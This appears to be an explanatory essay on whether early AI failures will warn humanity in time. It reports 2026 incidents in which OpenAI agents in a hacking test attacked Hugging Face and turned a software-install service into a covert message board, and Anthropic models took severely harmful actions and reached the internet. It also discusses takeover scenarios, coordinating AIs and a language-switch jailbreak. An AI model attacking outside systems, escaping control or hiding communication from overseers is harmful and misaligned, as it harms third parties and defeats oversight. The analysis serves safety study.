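People can fail to act on a warning even when they all agree on the facts. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the seals in its booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each of those shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Challenger is a difficult case for Schilling, an optimistic aerospace engineer, because the shuttle program had what he expects for AI, a series of minor failures that experts noticed and had time to study.

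OpenAI handled its agents similarly in June and July. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 had correctly identified its unusual behavior, but an agent that attacks things during a hacking test is easy to regard as normal. After the crash a week later, the company repaired the flaws that the agents had used, which gave it unjustified confidence, and restarted the tests even though its security leaders had not understood what the message board meant.

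Some warnings have also worked. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a computer worm that spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had set up a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies, and a court later convicted Morris of computer fraud. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how the attack differed from Morris's worm and why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same law. He also suggested that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

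The Morris worm probably led to action because it harmed strangers, who had no reason to keep quiet, and because an emergency center was cheap. The attack on Hugging Face also harmed an outsider with no reason to keep quiet. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the outside world might have learned much less, and Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents.

Companies sometimes act on smaller warnings too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It published this account on July 20, the day it realized that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a company can evidently respond well to one warning while missing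 a larger one.

### What changed after the incidents

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It delayed its most advanced training runs, and the largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Monitors must now read models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the default on June 27 would have been to pause, if the alert had counted as serious enough. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because of the abilities of its then forthcoming Astra model, so it might have adopted some of them without the attack.

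Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 after finding signs that its models had reached the internet. It has since added tests based on the incidents and set conditions for outside companies that run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain the improvement,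 but it found no single cause for the original behavior.

Some of the most useful changes may be in who investigates, since outsiders have less reason than a developer to decide that a failure was only a configuration error. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. OpenAI let METR's researchers see over a thousand full transcripts, though it set the scope and could remove confidential material. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to its employees and to records outside the period of the incidents.

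The clearest government response is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US Congress on July 23. They cited the Hugging Face attack as an example, but it did not prompt the bill. According to the news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to report certain grave events, including a loss of control over a model, but only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a developer might not have to report a similar attack.

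## If early attempts fail, must humanity still get the capable AI right the first time?

If any AI ever becomes able to take over, humanity must get that one right the first time, because nobody could undo the failure. Early failures can still help a great deal, since developers can learn from them how to train safer AIs, and the public may decide to slow development or keep any AI from becoming that powerful. But Schilling's four-step argument requires both that warnings come and that they are enough, and the first does not guarantee the second.

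### The step nobody can test

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people's alignment method has to work the first time a misaligned AI could kill everyone. People usually solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again, but they couldn't try again if the AI killed everyone. In a passage that Joe Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything. He thinks they would then learn what works within a century.

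Developers can safely test an AI only while it has no real chance of taking over. Good behavior in safe situations therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones, a problem that Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls "generalization without room for mistakes". More safe tests do not solve this. If an AI passes all of 3,000 random tests, a common statistical rule puts its failure rate on such tests below about one in 1,000. But the rule covers only situations like those tested, and a real opportunity to take over is not among them.

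Carlsmith gives several reasons why the lessons might not carry over. Developers may accidentally reward lies they cannot detect, or the AI may work against their tests. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs improve. For example, an AI that is extremely good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

Having to succeed the first time is not always frightening, though. Carlsmith points out that your first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People landed on the moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough from safer missions. The objection therefore depends on whether weak AIs are similar enough to strong ones for people to learn what they need from the weak ones.

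### When is there a first critical try?

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and he distinguishes four kinds.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. If one laboratory's AI improved itself so quickly that within weeks no government or rival AI could stop it, everyone's survival would depend on what that AI did. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to avoid this situation by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single AI, with widely distributed power and good defenses.

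A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could win together and are able to cooperate. For example, a country might use one powerful AI to stop hackers, another to run its weapons and a third to supervise the first two. Even if none of them could take over alone, the three might be able to together. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because the natural defense against a powerful AI is other powerful AIs. People could rely more on tools that do not pursue goals of their own, and try to stop the AIs from communicating privately. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face turned a service for installing software into a message board, so blocking communication may be difficult even with today's AIs.

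AIs can have a short-term correlation advantage without cooperating. Suppose a war breaks out, and many AIs independently conclude that this is a good time to seize power. If enough of them act within a few days, people cannot deal with them all. One AI's rebellion could have the same effect if others hurry to join the likely winner. Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage even harder to avoid, since cutting off communication between the AIs is not enough to prevent it.

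A long-term correlation advantage is similar, but the separate grabs for power add up over a longer period. One AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across data centers, and another might do the same in a different country six months later. People can keep the losses from accumulating by shutting down the first AI before the second escapes. Schilling's expectation is most reassuring here, because catching early rogue AIs directly prevents the critical try.

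An AI's chance of winning may rise gradually from one model to the next, so people may not know when the first critical try is happening. Surviving it would not end the danger, because a more powerful AI would bring a new critical try. But Carlsmith notes that success would give the developers evidence that their methods work, as well as a safe AI that could help them with the next one.

A failure could also become permanent before any AI is able to take over, if a misaligned model helps train its successor and leaves the takeover to it.

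### Learning the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. A disaster that served as a warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might respond by fixing the wrong problem.

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might conclude that the real danger is bad people, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. Either way, the disaster would speed up the development of superintelligence.

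Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers understand their models well enough to learn from failures as engineers do. NASA traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. NASA could learn so much from one fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and already had a nearly working design. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behavior to its parts in this way, so they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

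The incidents of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI could identify the flaws its agents had used to escape because they were in ordinary software, but Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's recklessness to a single cause.

Still, engineers can sometimes fix what they do not fully understand. The builders of the Saturn V moon rocket cured violent combustion instability in its main engines largely by trial and error, setting off small bombs inside running engines to see which designs recovered. Experience like this might make a propulsion engineer like Schilling optimistic. But those engineers could test the real engine at full power on the ground, and nobody can safely run an equivalent test on an AI that could take over.

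As for governments, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the COVID pandemic. Scientists still debate whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest virus research, but in August 2025 they found that such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. They allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials were already prepared to push for one, just as the September 11 attacks led to an invasion of Iraq that some American officials already wanted. So they object mainly to waiting for a warning.

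### Why no in-between?

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone, when developers can still test their ideas, and a time after, when those ideas have to work. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025), a reader called dvd asked why there would be no period in between, when either the AI or people might win.

dvd, whose background is in social science and national security, observed that even armies with vast advantages sometimes lose through bad luck. An AI of roughly human ability but with extraordinary hacking skills might fake a missile attack on radar screens and start a nuclear war, or the plan might fail. dvd could think of two reasons to ignore this period. AIs might improve so fast that it hardly matters, or they might be clever enough to wait until they are sure to win. dvd took the first possibility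 seriously but rejected the second, because humans often attack too early and an AI facing retraining might have to.

The commenter 1a3orn added that AIs may care much more about the near future than the distant one. Such AIs would rebel early for a modest prize, such as being left to live on a virtual farm. One of the book's defenders granted that people might get warning shots and could learn from them. But the defender argued that people would eventually face an overwhelming superintelligence and would get no second chance if they had missed anything. 1a3orn replied that the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" hides many assumptions about how sudden takeoff will be and how much the last AI will differ from the one before it.

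The answer probably depends mainly on how much the first AI able to win resembles those that people have already caught and studied. If it is only slightly more capable, the lessons from earlier cases have a good chance of carrying over. They are much less useful if it thinks in a new way or has far more power.

The defender also told dvd that warnings are a reason to doubt that anyone will build the dangerous AI, but not to think it would be safe. dvd thought they were "a bit of both". If an AI could plausibly win a war against humanity and does nothing hostile, there is a fair chance it is harmless.

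How reassuring the absence of an attack would be depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to attack at that stage. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would attack 60 percent of the time, the absence of an attack lowers the chance of misalignment to about 29 percent. If it would attack only 5 percent of the time because it usually prefers to wait, the chance falls only to about 49 percent.

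dvd also argued that a war with an AI would turn speculation into evidence and might create the political will to stop development. Another commenter objected that destroying a rogue AI would not show anyone how to train a safe one. dvd answered that people could probably stop building such AIs at that point, but did not recommend this as a plan, because the clearest evidence comes only when the AI might actually win.

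A simple example shows how much depends on when people stop. Suppose five successive AIs each make one attempt, with chances of success of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The chance that people defeat all five is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 40 percent.

If they stop development after the second attempt, their chance of surviving is about 93 percent.

People could also try to prolong the in-between period by making a takeover harder. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defense of the book, Raemon discusses the objection that no sharp line separates AIs that can outthink humanity from those that cannot. If so, better defenses might keep even quite powerful AIs beatable. Raemon found this interesting but doubted some of the assumptions behind plans that rely on it.

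### Does gradual progress give people more than one chance?

Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible* (2025) that humanity might not need to get the capable AI right the first time if it could learn from weaker ones. Max Harms, of the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers might have good spacecraft and plenty of relevant experience, but they would still have only one chance. Beating a weaker AI would likewise provide useful information, but not experience with an AI strong enough to win.

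Harms also thought that the first AI able to take over might be the first to plot seriously, because weaker AIs would gain nothing from plotting.

Collier replied that Harms was assuming a misaligned superintelligence could take over. She argued that this depends on the world as well as on the AI. A plan that requires new biology, for example, might need many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of AIs that exceed human experts but cannot take over alone, and she expected the outcome to depend on how people respond.

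She also asked why studying today's failures would not help contain a future AI that was only a stronger version of today's models. A defender of the book answered with one of its examples. Companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse to give methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped get around this. The example shows how a safeguard can fail in a new situation. It also shows why survivable failures are useful, since companies that learn of a gap can work on closing it.

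Harms seems to be counting chances with an AI that can win, where by definition people can fail only once, while Collier seems to be counting chances with AIs similar enough to learn from. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people must get the first critical try right, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. They can study deception in weaker models, for instance, and keep training AIs as their abilities grow, so that no model has to go from weak to strong in one leap.

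Christiano worried more about whether people would use these opportunities. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him less confident.

### How the speed of takeoff matters

People often confuse the claim that warnings will come with the claim that they will be enough. The book's defenders can accept that warnings will come but deny that they will be enough. Someone else could believe that a clear warning would be enough but that none will come, because misaligned AIs will wait.

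A fast takeoff makes both claims less likely. Even if an early attempt failed, people might not have time to understand it. The outside investigation of Anthropic's incidents alone will take at least eight weeks.

A slow takeoff makes warnings more likely and gives people longer to respond. It also makes each AI more like the last, so lessons are more likely to carry over. But the first AI able to win would still be a new test. A slow takeoff also gives people time to put AIs in charge of more of the economy and armed forces, which could make it very disruptive to shut them down after a warning.

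In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander concluded that people who expect a slower takeoff should put less effort into settling every technical detail in advance and more into preparing to steer governments and companies. Yudkowsky answered that progress can look smooth in retrospect but sudden at the time. Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It would reach about 73, well below the human average, after six years and about 219 a year later.

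*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a middle estimate of the speed of AI progress. It predicts that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. At that pace, a government that took a year to respond to a warning would face AIs several years more advanced than the one that prompted the warning.
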